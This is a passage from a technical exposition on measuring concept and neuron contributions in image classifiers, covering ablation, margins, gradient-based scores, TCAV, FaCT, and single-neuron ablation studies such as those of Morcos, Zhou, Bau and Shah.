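Grant and colleagues suggest two further safeguards. One is to compare the ReLU neurons an edit activates with those active on natural data. This can expose a hidden pathway but doesn't show what the contribution would have been without it. The other, for methods that learn which directions to edit, is an additional training objective that keeps the edited activation close to the average of real activations with the intended values. In a synthetic task, the distance between edited and natural activations fell from 0.032 to 0.007, while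 the edits still had the intended effect more than 99 per cent of the time. This objective requires knowing which real activations have the intended values. Grant and colleagues tested this version only in simple settings and warn that a smaller distance doesn't rule out hidden pathways.

An analyst can avoid hidden pathways by removing the concept at the penultimate layer, because only the linear head follows it and there are no neurons left to switch on. Removing a given amount of stripes then changes the logit by the same amount whatever the original activation. However, the test covers only this last step, not how earlier layers used the stripes to build the concepts that reach the penultimate layer.

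## From a removal to a contribution score

The toy calculations measured a concept's contribution as a change in the logit, but an analyst can compare any output s for the original activation a and the edited activation a′:

contribution = s(a) − s(a′)

A positive contribution means the output was higher with the concept present than with it removed. The output can be a logit, a probability, a label or the difference between two logits. The same removal can change one of these a lot and another not at all.

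### Logit, probability, label and margin

Suppose a classifier has only two classes, "fire engine" and "school bus". In one photograph, red paint adds 3 to the fire engine logit, a ladder adds 2 and wheels add 1, so the logit is 6. The school bus logit is 2.5, and we assume for now that none of the three concepts affects it. The margin is the fire engine logit minus the school bus logit, which is 3.5 here.

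| Removed | Fire engine logit | Margin | Probability of "fire engine" | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 3.5 | 0.97 | fire engine |
| Red | 3 | 0.5 | 0.62 | fire engine |
| Ladder | 4 | 1.5 | 0.82 | fire engine |
| Wheels | 5 | 2.5 | 0.92 | fire engine |
| Red and ladder | 1 | −1.5 | 0.18 | school bus |

Red contributes 3 to the logit and 0.35 to the probability. Removing red or any other single concept leaves the label unchanged, but removing red and the ladder together changes it to "school bus". The label is therefore a coarse output for one image. It is more useful over many images, where a concept's contribution is the drop in accuracy when the analyst removes it from all of them.

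Using the probability has a different problem, because a concept's contribution then depends on how confident the network already is. Removing the ladder lowers the probability by 0.15 when the red paint is present and by 0.44 when the paint has already been removed, although the ladder adds 2 logits in both cases. The softmax is nearly flat when one class is far ahead, so every concept seems to matter little in a confident prediction. The drops from removing each of the three concepts separately add up to 0.55, but removing all three at once lowers the probability by 0.89.

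The margin avoids this because it is a difference between logits. It also equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two classes' probabilities, however many other classes there are. Unlike the logit of one class, it reflects how the removal changes the rival's logit. Suppose that wheels also contribute 2 to the school bus's logit of 2.5. Removing them leaves the fire engine at 5 and the school bus at 0.5, so the margin grows from 3.5 to 4.5 and the probability of "fire engine" rises to 0.99. Wheels then contribute +1 to the fire engine logit but −1 to the margin, because they are stronger evidence for a school bus than for a fire engine.

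In *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) examined a real case of this kind, in which their network labelled a basketball picture "volleyball". Concepts for a ball, jerseys, a person in a sports shirt and limbs contributed to both logits, while one other concept contributed only to "volleyball" and another only to "basketball". An explanation of the volleyball logit alone would have correctly listed the ball as evidence for volleyball, but the ball doesn't explain the mistake to the extent that it also raised the basketball logit.

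The right output to measure therefore depends on the question. The change in a class's logit measures how much evidence the concept supplies for that class. The change in the margin helps explain why the network preferred that class to a particular rival, and a change in the label shows that the decision depended on the concept. With more than two classes, the margin over one rival doesn't determine the label, because a third class may have the highest logit after the removal.

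### When contributions add up

At the penultimate layer, a concept's contribution to a logit is its coefficient times the dot product of its vector and the class weights, as in the toy layer. Writing the activation as a sum of concepts and a residual shows how the contributions combine:

y = u₁(v₁·w) + … + uₖ(vₖ·w) + r·w + b

With a zero baseline, removing concept i deletes the term uᵢ(vᵢ·w) and leaves the others unchanged. The concepts' contributions therefore add up to the logit minus the residual's share r·w and the constant b. The order of removal doesn't matter, because no other concept's coefficient appears in that term. For the margin between two classes, w becomes the difference between their weight vectors. The formula also applies to a convolutional layer if the network then only averages over positions and takes the linear step. In that case, uᵢ is the concept's coefficient averaged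 over positions.

The sum of the concepts' contributions is the part of a logit that the dictionary accounts for. If the concepts contribute 3 to a logit of 9, the other 6 come from the residual and the constant, so a ranking of the concepts explains only a small part of the prediction.

At earlier layers, the contributions need not add up, because the head contains neurons that respond to combinations of concepts. Suppose one neuron in the head computes ReLU(stripes + horse shape − 1), both concepts have a coefficient of 1, and the zebra logit equals this neuron's value, which is 1. Removing either concept alone brings the logit to 0, so each contributes 1, and the contributions total 2 for a logit of 1. Both contributions are correct, since the prediction depended entirely on each concept, but they aren't shares of the logit. One way to get contributions that add up is to use Shapley values,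 which average each concept's contribution over all orders of removal.

### Gradients in place of removal

Measuring contributions by ablation takes one run of the head for every concept. A gradient is much cheaper, because a single backward pass through the head gives a derivative for all of them. Most gradient scores start from the directional derivative that Kim and colleagues use in TCAV:

S(x) = v·∇g(a)

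Here v is the concept vector scaled to length one, and ∇g(a) is the gradient of the class's logit at the image's activation. S(x) is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation starts to move along v. The TCAV score is the share of the class's images for which S(x) is positive.

In the networks Kim and colleagues tested, some results matched common sense, such as red being important for fire engines and Siberian huskies for dogsleds. A high score for huskies means that, in most dogsled pictures, a little more "husky" would raise the dogsled logit. The score doesn't measure how large the rise would be, and a picture can count toward it without containing a husky.

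The TCAV score depends only on the sign of S(x), not its size. A concept that barely raises the logit in every image gets a score of 1, the same as a concept that dominates every prediction. At the penultimate layer, the gradient is w for every image, so the score of a given vector can only be 0 or 1. The significance test described earlier checks whether the score differs reliably from 0.5, so it doesn't measure size either. Kim and colleagues note that one could use the magnitudes instead of the signs.

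The simplest way to turn a rate into an amount is to multiply it by the concept's coefficient:

gradient times input = uᵢ × ∂y/∂uᵢ

This assumes that the logit changes at the same rate all the way down to a coefficient of zero. Integrated gradients drops that assumption by averaging the derivative along a straight path from the baseline to the image. With a zero baseline, the formula is

integrated gradients = uᵢ × average of ∂y/∂uᵢ at αu, for α from 0 to 1

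Fel and colleagues adapted both methods from pixels to concepts and approximated the average with 30 points along the path. The table compares the two methods with ablation for heads that respond only to stripes, each in a different way.

| Head's response to stripes | Coefficient | Effect of ablation | Derivative | Gradient times input | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional: 1.5u | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
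| Proportional: 1.5u | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Levels off: u up to 2, then flat | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Starts late: 4 × ReLU(u − 2) | 3 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

A derivative measures how sensitive the logit is to stripes, not how much they contributed to it, so it can be large when the image contains no stripes. It can also be zero when stripes supplied the entire logit, because the network can be saturated, so that slightly more or less of the concept makes no difference. TCAV would not count such an image as positively influenced by stripes. Gradient times input is also zero under saturation, and it overstates the effect threefold when the head responds only above a threshold.

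Integrated gradients matches ablation in every row because the average rate of change along a path, multiplied by the length of the path, is the total change. With several concepts, the two may not match, because the path lowers all the coefficients together. For the neuron that needs both stripes and a horse shape, the derivative is 0 in the lower half of the path and 1 in the upper half, so integrated gradients gives each concept 0.5. These scores add up to the logit of 1, but removing either concept alone lowers the logit by the full 1. Gradient times input also gives each concept 1, so it happens to match ablation here.

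At the penultimate layer, most of these differences disappear. Fel and colleagues derived what each method gives there:

- The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over slightly noisy copies of the coefficients, both give the sensitivity vᵢ·w.
- Gradient times input, integrated gradients and ablation give the amount uᵢ(vᵢ·w). The paper's appendix prints half of this for integrated gradients, but the gradient is constant along the path, so the factor of one half should not be there.
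- RISE, which averages the output over random partial removals, gives a different number but ranks the concepts in the same order as ablation.
- VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients, gives zero for every concept, because the gradient of a linear function never varies.

At this layer, computing the exact contribution takes one multiplication per concept, so an analyst has no reason to use a substitute. At earlier layers, a gradient does save computation, but it only approximates the contribution.

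All these scores treat a concept as a fixed direction. Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, instead allow the strength of a concept to be any smooth function c(a) of the activation. In practice they obtain it by training a copy of the classifier further until it predicts the concept. For a single concept, their score is

CG = (∇c·∇y) / ‖∇c‖²

The score gives the change in the logit per unit of change in the concept when the activation moves in the direction that changes the concept fastest. If the concept is linear, ∇c is the same vector v everywhere, and the only difference from the TCAV derivative is that the score divides by ‖v‖² instead of ‖v‖.

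The division can reverse a ranking. Bai and colleagues give the example of a network with the output y = 0.1x₀ + x₁, in which the concepts are the two inputs. Increasing x₁ by one unit raises y ten times as much as increasing x₀ by one unit. If the analyst works at a hidden layer that stores x₀ at a hundredth of its size, the TCAV derivative is 10 for x₀ and 1 for x₁, which is the wrong order. The Concept Gradient is still 0.1 for x₀ and 1 for x₁. They add that the choice of division made little difference in practice, probably because trained networks rarely rescale their values this much.

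The Concept Gradient is also directly related to ablation. For stripes in the toy layer, v·w is 1.5 and ‖v‖² is 5, so the score is 0.3. Multiplying this by the concept's value, a·v = 19, gives 5.7, which is exactly the effect of projecting out stripes. So when the concept and the head are both linear, the Concept Gradient is the effect of projection per unit of the concept's value, and it shares projection's drawback of counting some of the grass as stripes.

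Bai and colleagues also score several concepts jointly, holding the others fixed while scoring each one, but this can give strange results when concepts overlap. If y = x₀ + x₁ and the concepts are c₀ = x₀ and c₁ = x₀ + 0.1x₁, scoring them separately gives 1 for c₀ and about 1.1 for c₁. Scoring them jointly gives −9 and 10, because raising c₀ without changing c₁ means lowering x₁ by ten times as much.

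They prefer the separate scores because these agreed better with human-labelled attributes. Also using human labels, they report that the Concept Gradient's 30 highest-ranked concepts included more of the relevant ones than TCAV's did, by 6 per cent at each method's best layer and by 30 per cent averaged over layers. But agreement with human labels is a weak test of a contribution score, since a network may rely on attributes that people consider irrelevant.

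### Predicting ablation effects from correlations

Analysts often choose concepts without using gradients, by looking for dictionary entries whose coefficients are high when a certain output occurs. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Guo, Li and Chen (2026) tested how well discovery scores based on this association predict the effect of changing an entry. They used sparse autoencoders on four language models (GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B) but did not test an image classifier. They measured the output as the log-probability of the correct answer in tasks such as naming a country's language.

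Guo and colleagues compared two ways of predicting each ablation's effect, a regression of the output on the entry's coefficient over many prompts and the gradient at the prompt in question. Among ablations that changed the output, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91 to 97 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and the regression did so in 17 to 35 per cent.

The regression does worse than a coin toss partly because it uses an entry's coefficient only at the last position in the text. It therefore predicts no effect for an entry that is active only earlier, which the comparison counts as wrong. Regressions on coefficients averaged over all positions largely avoided this problem but still overstated the gradient's estimate overall.

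When completing a sentence about the language people speak in Turkey, Gemma-2-9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. Removing the entry that a discovery score ranked highest barely changed that probability. Removing the entry ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that entry had been lowering the probability of the right answer. Guo and colleagues picked this example after seeing the overall results, but they also found the pattern in groups of entries. In every model and task they compared, sets of up to ten entries chosen by gradient had larger average ablation effects on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation.

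The percentages may not apply to image classifiers, but the reason for the gap does. If stripes and grass always occurred together in the same proportion, all activations would lie on one line, and two heads that respond to grass in opposite ways could still give identical outputs for every image. No statistic computed from those images could predict the effect of removing only the grass. The gradient can provide this information because it is computed from the head itself.

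Gradients are also less accurate for large changes. When Guo and colleagues added a small amount of a concept instead of removing it, the gradient predicted the change almost perfectly. When they added five times the largest coefficient they had observed, the actual change differed from the prediction by more than half the predicted size for most entries. Removing an entry is a smaller step, but still a finite one. An analyst with too many concepts to ablate can use gradients to choose candidates and then ablate those.

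### A network built to make contributions add up

Another way to get exact contributions at earlier layers is to change the network. FaCT ("faithful concept traces"), a design by Parchami-Araghi and colleagues, combines B-cos layers with a sparse autoencoder that has no constants. In this design, the contributions of the concepts at any chosen layer add up to the logit.

A B-cos neuron has a weight vector ŵ of length one and no added constant. For an input x, it computes

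(ŵ·x) × |cos(ŵ, x)|^(B−1)

The cosine factor reduces the neuron's output when the input is poorly aligned with the weights, which makes the layer non-linear. But for any given input, the factor is a fixed number, so the layer multiplies the input by a matrix, W(x), that depends on the input. Stacking such layers multiplies their matrices together, which gives a single matrix.

The autoencoder sits inside the network, and the head receives only its reconstruction. The predictions therefore don't depend on any residual. With no constants anywhere, each logit of the class in question is exactly

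y = W₁(u)u₁ + … + Wₖ(u)uₖ

after adding up each concept's terms over all positions. Each term is that concept's contribution. In one example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer supplies 4.3 per cent of the logit for "school bus". The same method divides a late concept among earlier ones, so that a "curve" concept supplies 2.9 per cent of a "wheel" concept.

These contributions are not ablation effects, because the weights W(u) depend on all the coefficients, so removing one concept changes the weights of the others. For example, suppose a single B-cos neuron has B = 2 and weights (0.6, 0.8), and two concepts have coefficients (3, 4). The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. The concepts contribute 1.8 and 3.2. Removing the first concept leaves (0, 4), which lowers the cosine to 0.8 and the output to 3.2 × 0.8 =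 2.56. The effect of the removal is 2.44, not 1.8. For the second concept, the effect is 3.92, not 3.2. FaCT gives a complete account of how the network arrived at its logit for an image, but it doesn't give the logit that the network would have produced without a given concept.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did check that the two are related. For 50 random ImageNet classes with eight images each, they removed concepts in order of contribution and recorded the logit and the accuracy. Both fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by plain gradient or by Sobol indices, which are scores based on the variance of the output under random partial removals. The gap was largest at early layers. The comparison somewhat disadvantaged the Sobol indices, because the dictionaries were so large that the team had to estimate the indices from far fewer samples than usual, which still took over 32,000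 runs per image. The comparison also left out gradient times input, which would have been a stronger baseline than the plain gradient.

Removing only a few concepts at an early layer made accuracy collapse, and these concepts turned out to be active in every image. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that they represent the average activation, which the autoencoder needs for every reconstruction. An ordinary autoencoder can store the average in its constant terms, but this one has none and has to use dictionary entries. A full list of contributions to a logit can therefore include large ones that don't correspond to anything particular in the picture. When the team kept the always-active concepts in place, the collapse disappeared, and FaCT's ordering still did best.

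Accuracy on ImageNet drops by less than 3 per cent compared with the same B-cos networks without autoencoders. The main limitation is that the method only explains networks built this way, not existing classifiers with ordinary layers. Exact contributions also don't guarantee that the concepts are understandable. In a study, 38 participants rated FaCT's concepts as much easier to interpret than single B-cos channels, but some concepts still received low ratings.

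### One image or a whole class

Ablation gives a contribution for one image, while a TCAV score describes a class. The simplest way to get a class-level score from ablation is to average the contributions over the class's images, but the average can hide how much they vary. A concept that contributes 5 in a tenth of the images and nothing in the rest has the same average as a concept that contributes 0.5 in all of them. A concept whose contribution is positive in half of the images and equally negative in the other half has an average of zero.

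Fel and colleagues keep the scores for single images and summarise them with two numbers for each concept. A concept's prevalence is the share of the class's images in which it has the largest contribution. Its reliability is the classifier's accuracy on those images.

For "lemon" in a ResNet50, peel texture was the top concept in 90 per cent of the images. A concept for piles of round, yellow objects was rarely the top one, and when it was, the network was right only 40 per cent of the time. The image-level scores also helped to explain errors. The network labelled an orange as a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because its shape resembled a lemon wedge. A class-level ranking would put peel texture first for "lemon", so it could not explain the error on the cathedral.

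Prevalence counts only the top concept in each image, so a concept that comes a close second in every image scores zero. Reliability does not measure the effect of ablating a concept. Accuracy may be low on images where "pile of round, yellow objects" ranks first simply because those images are hard to classify. To find out whether the concept causes the errors, an analyst would have to remove it from those images and see whether accuracy improves.

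### Concepts that are absent

With a zero baseline, a concept that isn't in the image has a contribution of exactly zero, because uᵢ(vᵢ·w) is zero when uᵢ is, even though the concept's absence may have affected the prediction. For example, a classifier may label a dog an Irish setter partly because the dog lacks the snout of a related breed. If each unit of the snout's coefficient lowers the setter logit by 2, and the coefficient averages 0.5 across the dataset, then an image without the snout has a setter logit 1 higher than it would have with the average amount. Using the dataset mean as the baseline gives the absent snout a contribution of +1, since (0 − 0.5) × (−2) = 1.

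*What is Missing?* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, 2026) studies how common this is in neurons. It defines a neuron as encoding the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the image lowers the neuron's activation. Such a neuron can arise from a negative weight on whatever detects the concept and a positive input from something else, so that the neuron is active by default and the concept suppresses it.

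The test on real classifiers used the 100 images that most activated each neuron in the last layer before classification. A 48 × 48 pixel patch was pasted into a random corner of each image. The patch was either random or one of those that activated the neuron least. The table gives the average activation.

| Network | No patch | Random patch | Patch that excites the neuron least |
|---|---|---|---|
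| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 |

In the two convolutional networks, the suppressing patches removed most of the activation while random patches had little effect, so the drop probably didn't come just from pasting something unnatural into the picture. The evidence is weaker for ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where a random patch produced nearly half of the drop. Hesse and colleagues also looked at individual neurons and often found that a neuron excited by features of one class was suppressed by features of a similar class, as with the Border Collie and the Leonberger. They based this on examples and did not count how often it happens.

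The study concerns neurons and assumes that concepts align with them, but the same problem arises for any direction, and the study's remedy also works for concept ablation. To find the concepts whose absence supports "Irish setter", an analyst can remove concepts from pictures of other dogs and record how the setter logit changes. If removing a spaniel's snout raises the logit, the spaniel snout has a negative contribution, and its absence from setter pictures supports the "Irish setter" prediction.

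Ignoring the absence of a concept can leave a bias in place. Hesse and colleagues trained a classifier of skin lesions on images in which every benign lesion had a colourful patch and no malignant one did. They then tried to correct the classifier with a standard method that penalises it during training if the patch affects the "benign" output. On images without patches, average accuracy rose from 51 to 77 per cent. But when they put patches on the malignant images, the network recognised only 17 per cent of them, because it still treated a missing patch as a sign of malignancy. For a malignant image without a patch, ablating the patch concept with a zero baseline would have shown no contribution.

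Also penalising the patch's effect on the "malignant" output brought average accuracy on images without patches to 81 per cent, the same as for a network trained on unbiased images. The corrected network recognised 88 per cent of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43 per cent with one, so some bias seems to remain, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that the correction removed it.

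## What removing single neurons has shown

In 2018, two groups of researchers removed neurons from image classifiers one at a time and disagreed about whether individual neurons are worth studying. One group found that neurons responding mainly to a single class were no more important than the others. The other found that each neuron mattered a great deal, but only for a few classes. Both groups ablated neurons in much the same way, and they disagreed mostly because they measured different outputs.

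### Selective neurons and overall performance

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, gave each neuron a score for class selectivity. They averaged the neuron's activation over the test images of each class, then compared the highest of these averages, μ₁, with the mean activation over all the other classes, μ₂:

selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂)

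Scores range from 0, for a neuron that is equally active for every class, to 1, for a neuron that is active for only one class. Morcos and colleagues then set neurons to zero one at a time and recorded how much the test loss rose. Training minimises the loss, which rises when the network gives the correct labels lower probabilities.

In three networks, selective neurons were not clearly more important than unselective ones, judging by how much the loss rose when they were removed. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the rank correlation between selectivity and importance was −0.428, so removing more selective neurons tended to raise the loss less. The correlation was 0.095 in a small network trained on handwritten digits. In a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective neurons did no more damage than removing unselective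 ones.

On CIFAR-10, most of the negative correlation between class selectivity and importance came from the early layers, and the two were unrelated in later layers. Pooling the layers may also have exaggerated the correlation, because neurons in early layers are on average less selective and more damaging to remove. It is safer to conclude that class selectivity doesn't predict a neuron's importance than that selective neurons are unimportant.

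Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective neurons may even harm a network, and that explanations based on them may mislead. They added that they had measured selectivity for classes, not for features. The distinction matters for concepts because several classes can share one. A neuron in the CIFAR-10 network that responded equally strongly to the fur of cats, dogs, deer and horses, and to nothing else, would score only 0.5 for class selectivity, even though its meaning would be clear.

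They also found that networks differ in how much they depend on individual neurons, even when they share the same design and training data. Of 200 networks trained on CIFAR-10, the five that did best on new images withstood ablation better than the five that did worst. Batch normalisation, a training technique that rescales activations, made networks more robust to ablation and their neurons less class-selective.

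### Damage to single classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that overall performance does not show what a neuron does. They removed neurons from AlexNet and ResNet18 classifiers and measured accuracy separately for each class. One neuron in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on 365 kinds of scene responds to beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but lowered accuracy by 23 points for "youth hostel" and 15 for "bedroom". Averaged over 365 classes, those two losses lower overall accuracy by only about 0.1 points.

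Removing other neurons in the bed neuron's layer also had large effects on individual classes. More than half of the layer's neurons lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points when removed, and removing a neuron that responds to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the "waterfall" class by 50 points. Yet removing any single neuron in the three plotted layers changed overall accuracy by less than one point.

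The two sets of results are compatible. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that removing a more selective neuron does less damage to overall accuracy, but they also found that it does more damage to accuracy on the worst-affected class. An analyst who wants to explain why a picture received the label "bedroom" needs the class-level result, because a neuron can be essential to that label while hardly affecting overall accuracy.

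The concept a neuron responds to, such as "bed", only partly predicts which class depends on it, so naming the concept can't replace ablation. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict the class most harmed by removing a neuron, based on how well the neuron matched each of about 1,200 labelled concepts. They fitted it on neurons from three networks and tested it on neurons from two others that had started from different random values. It was right for 38.7 per cent of the neurons, far better than guessing among 365 classes but still wrong for most of them.

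They also removed several neurons in sequence, at each step choosing the one whose removal most reduced accuracy on a given class. Averaged over all classes, removing five neurons this way lowered accuracy on the class by about 28 points, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40. Removing the same number of random neurons made almost no difference.

### Random directions as a control

The damage to the worst-hit class is a maximum over hundreds of classes, so it will look fairly large even if the removal has no particular target. Any direction in activation space might also carry some information about some class. To find out whether neurons are special, Zhou and colleagues compared them with random directions. They rotated the activation at random, set one coordinate to zero and rotated it back:

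a′ = R⁻¹DRa

Here R is the rotation, and D sets a single coordinate to zero. Without D, the two rotations cancel and the network behaves as before. Applying D projects out a random direction, in the same way as one would project out a concept vector.

A two-neuron example illustrates how removing a neuron can differ from removing another direction. Suppose one neuron responds to beds and supplies the "bedroom" logit, while the other responds to water and supplies the "waterfall" logit. A picture of a bedroom gives the activations (6, 0), and a picture of a waterfall gives (0, 6). Removing the bed neuron lowers the bedroom picture's correct logit from 6 to 0 and doesn't affect the waterfall picture. Removing the direction halfway between the two neurons changes the activations to (3, −3) and (−3, 3), so each picture loses 3 from its correct logit and keeps its label. The total loss is 6 in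 both cases, but removing the neuron puts all of it on one class.

The real networks behaved similarly. In AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer and in the last group of layers in ResNet18, removing a neuron did more damage to the worst-hit class than removing a random direction did. Taking the maximum over many classes can't explain the gap, because Zhou and colleagues also took the maximum for the random directions. Removing a neuron also reduced overall accuracy more, but that difference was tiny. The class-specific evidence is therefore somewhat concentrated along the neuron axes, which agrees with Network Dissection's finding that random mixtures of neurons match fewer recognisable concepts.

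Random directions are a weak comparison, however. In a layer of 256 neurons, a random direction mixes a little of nearly every neuron, so the control shows that the neuron axes are not arbitrary, but it doesn't show that they are the best axes. A direction chosen to represent "bed" might matter more for bedrooms than any single neuron does.

The concentration also depends on training. Zhou and colleagues trained another AlexNet with dropout in the fifth convolutional layer, which switched off a random half of that layer's neurons at each training step. Removing any one of these neurons from the trained network reduced accuracy on single classes much less, and far fewer of them matched a recognisable concept. The network was 2 per cent less accurate, and neurons in the layer before became more important to individual classes. Batch normalisation also spread class-specific information over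 more neurons.

### Twenty neurons for one class

If several neurons share the evidence for a class, removing them together should reveal more than removing each alone. Bau, Zhu and colleagues tested this in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), using VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on the same 365 kinds of scene. They set the 512 neurons in its last convolutional layer to zero one at a time and ranked them by how much accuracy for a class fell. They then removed the top neurons together, without retraining the network.

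The four most important neurons for "ski resort" detect snow, mountains, houses and trees. The table gives two accuracies as percentages. The first is for telling ski resorts from all other scenes, with the two groups weighted equally, so chance is 50 per cent. The second is for choosing the right label from all 365, where chance is 0.27 per cent.

| Neurons in the layer | Ski resort or not | All 365 classes |
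|---|---|---|
| All 512 | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| Without the top 4 | 64.0 | not given |
| Without the top 20 | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| Only the top 20 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing 20 neurons almost destroyed the network's ability to recognise ski resorts but lowered overall accuracy by only 0.7 points. Other classes showed the same pattern. On average, accuracy for a class fell to 53.0 per cent when its 20 most important neurons were removed, but fell by only 3.6 points when only those 20 were kept. Bau and colleagues ranked the neurons on training images and measured the effects on separate images, so they did not pick neurons that just happened to matter for the test images.

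The last row shows that with only its 20 ski resort neurons, the network could still separate ski resorts from other scenes but could hardly classify anything else. Those 20 neurons still need all the earlier layers to produce their activations. Removing even the four most important neurons left accuracy well above chance, so the result does not show that a class depends on one neuron.

The neurons that ranked among the top four for many classes also matched labelled concepts more closely than neurons that were important to one class or none. A neuron can represent one concept clearly and still be important to many classes, because a concept such as snow can be evidence for several kinds of scene. This helps to explain why class selectivity was a poor guide to importance in 2018.

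Bau and colleagues found further support for their ranking in adversarial attacks, which change an image's pixels slightly so that the network mislabels it. One attack made the network label a ski resort "bedroom" without visibly changing the picture. It reduced the activity of the neurons for snow, mountains, houses and trees and increased the activity of those for beds, heads and sofas. Across 1,000 attacked images, the neurons that changed most were those that ablation had ranked as most important for the original class and the false one. The ranking therefore identifies neurons that also matter when the activations are not edited directly.

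### Ten neurons for the whole network

Removing a small group of neurons can greatly reduce a classifier's overall accuracy. In *Neuron Shapley*, Ghorbani and Zou (2020) used Shapley values to score all 17,216 filters of Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, by their effect on accuracy. Removing the top 10 filters lowered accuracy from 74 to 38 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. Removing 20 random filters did not change accuracy.

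Many of the highest-scoring filters are in early layers, where they respond to simple properties such as white or black areas and vertical stripes. Later layers build on their output, so removing them can affect every class. Bau and colleagues worked on the last convolutional layer and chose neurons for a single class, which explains why removing 20 had so little effect on the other classes. Because so many of the top filters are in early layers, removing 20 random filters from those same layers would have been a stricter control than removing 20 from the whole network.

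The choice of baseline matters here too. Ghorbani and Zou replaced each filter's output with its mean over a set of images, because this preserves the average signal that reaches the next layer. Zhou and colleagues used zero, as did Bau and colleagues. Morcos and colleagues found that replacing neurons with their mean did more damage than setting them to zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. We therefore cannot tell from these figures how much of the fall to 8 per cent is due to the filters and how much to the baseline.

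Ghorbani and Zou looked for filters that matter to a particular class, after excluding the fifth of filters that contributed most to overall accuracy. For "carousel", removing the top 10 remaining filters lowered accuracy to 20 per cent, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 8 per cent. When filters were ranked instead by conductance, a score based on integrated gradients, accuracy fell to 64 and 40 per cent. One of the critical filters for "zebra" responds to diagonal stripes. For "dumbbell", one responds to dumbbell-like shapes and another to people with bare arms, who often appear in photographs of dumbbells.

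Some neurons have negative contributions, so removing them improves a network. Ghorbani and Zou trained a small network, SqueezeNet, to classify faces by gender and tested it on a benchmark with equal numbers of darker-skinned and lighter-skinned men and women. It classified only 54.7 per cent of the black women correctly. Removing the filters with the most negative contributions raised this to 81.9 per cent, and the average over the benchmark from 84.9 to 91.7 per cent. Accuracy fell slightly on faces like those in its training data.

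### Predicting the effect of new removals

An analyst who knows what each neuron does when removed alone may still be unable to say what happens when many go at once. Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, made such predictions the test of a good score. Their method, COAR (component attribution via regression), has two steps for each image:

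1. Ablate a random subset of the network's components, run the image through the damaged network and record the margin between the correct class and its strongest rival. Repeat this many times with different subsets.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the margin from the list of components still in place.

The fitted model has the form

margin ≈ b + Σ wᵢ, summed over the components that remain

where wᵢ is the estimated contribution of component i. For a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the components were the 22,720 convolutional filters. Each run set the weights of a random 5 per cent of them to zero, which is 1,136 filters, and the procedure used 100,000 runs per image.

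Shah and colleagues then drew new random subsets and compared the predicted margins with the real ones. The average correlation was 0.65. It was 0.34 when they predicted the same margins by adding up the effects of removing each filter alone. The two methods therefore account for roughly 42 and 12 per cent of the variation, the squares of these correlations. For a smaller ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, the correlation was 0.74 when they removed 10 per cent of the filters, the same share as in the fitting step. It fell to 0.70 at 12.5 per cent and 0.68 at 15 per cent.

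This is a surprisingly good result for a model that ignores every interaction between filters, as Shah and colleagues point out, though it leaves more than half of the variation on ImageNet unexplained. The comparison also favours COAR because its weights describe a filter's average effect in a network that has lost many other filters, and the test uses networks damaged in the same way. Removing one filter alone measures its effect in the network that made the prediction, with every other filter intact, so it is still the better way to test whether that filter was necessary for the prediction.

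Setting filters to zero, like ablating concepts, can produce unnatural activations, and Shah and colleagues acknowledge that COAR's scores include the network's response to them. The scores are still accurate enough to guide changes to a network. Shah and colleagues removed eight of the ResNet-50's filters, which lowered accuracy on "chain-link fence" from 66 to 20 per cent without reducing overall accuracy. Removing three filters corrected one picture's label from "keyboard" to "ballpoint pen".

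In another experiment, the researchers knew in advance what the network had learned because they had put a blue square on half of the "airplane" pictures in the training data. Adding the square to test pictures lowered accuracy from 89 to 37 per cent. The researchers used COAR to compare ten pictures with and without the square, then removed the 25 filters it identified. Accuracy rose to 84 per cent on pictures with the square and changed by no more than one point on pictures without it. The effect of the square was therefore largely confined to about 1 per cent of the filters. An artificial square that always looks the same may be easier to isolate than a natural concept such as stripes.

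### What a network uses and what it needed to learn

Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, objected to the way both sides had argued in 2018. Ablation removes a neuron from a network that was trained with it, so it can show that the trained network uses the neuron, but not that a network has to learn such a neuron to classify well. AlexNet may rely on its bed neuron to recognise bedrooms, while another network may recognise them equally well from evidence spread over many neurons. A weak effect can also mislead, because other neurons may carry the same information as the removed one.

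They therefore changed the training instead of the trained network, by adding a term for selectivity to the loss:

loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity

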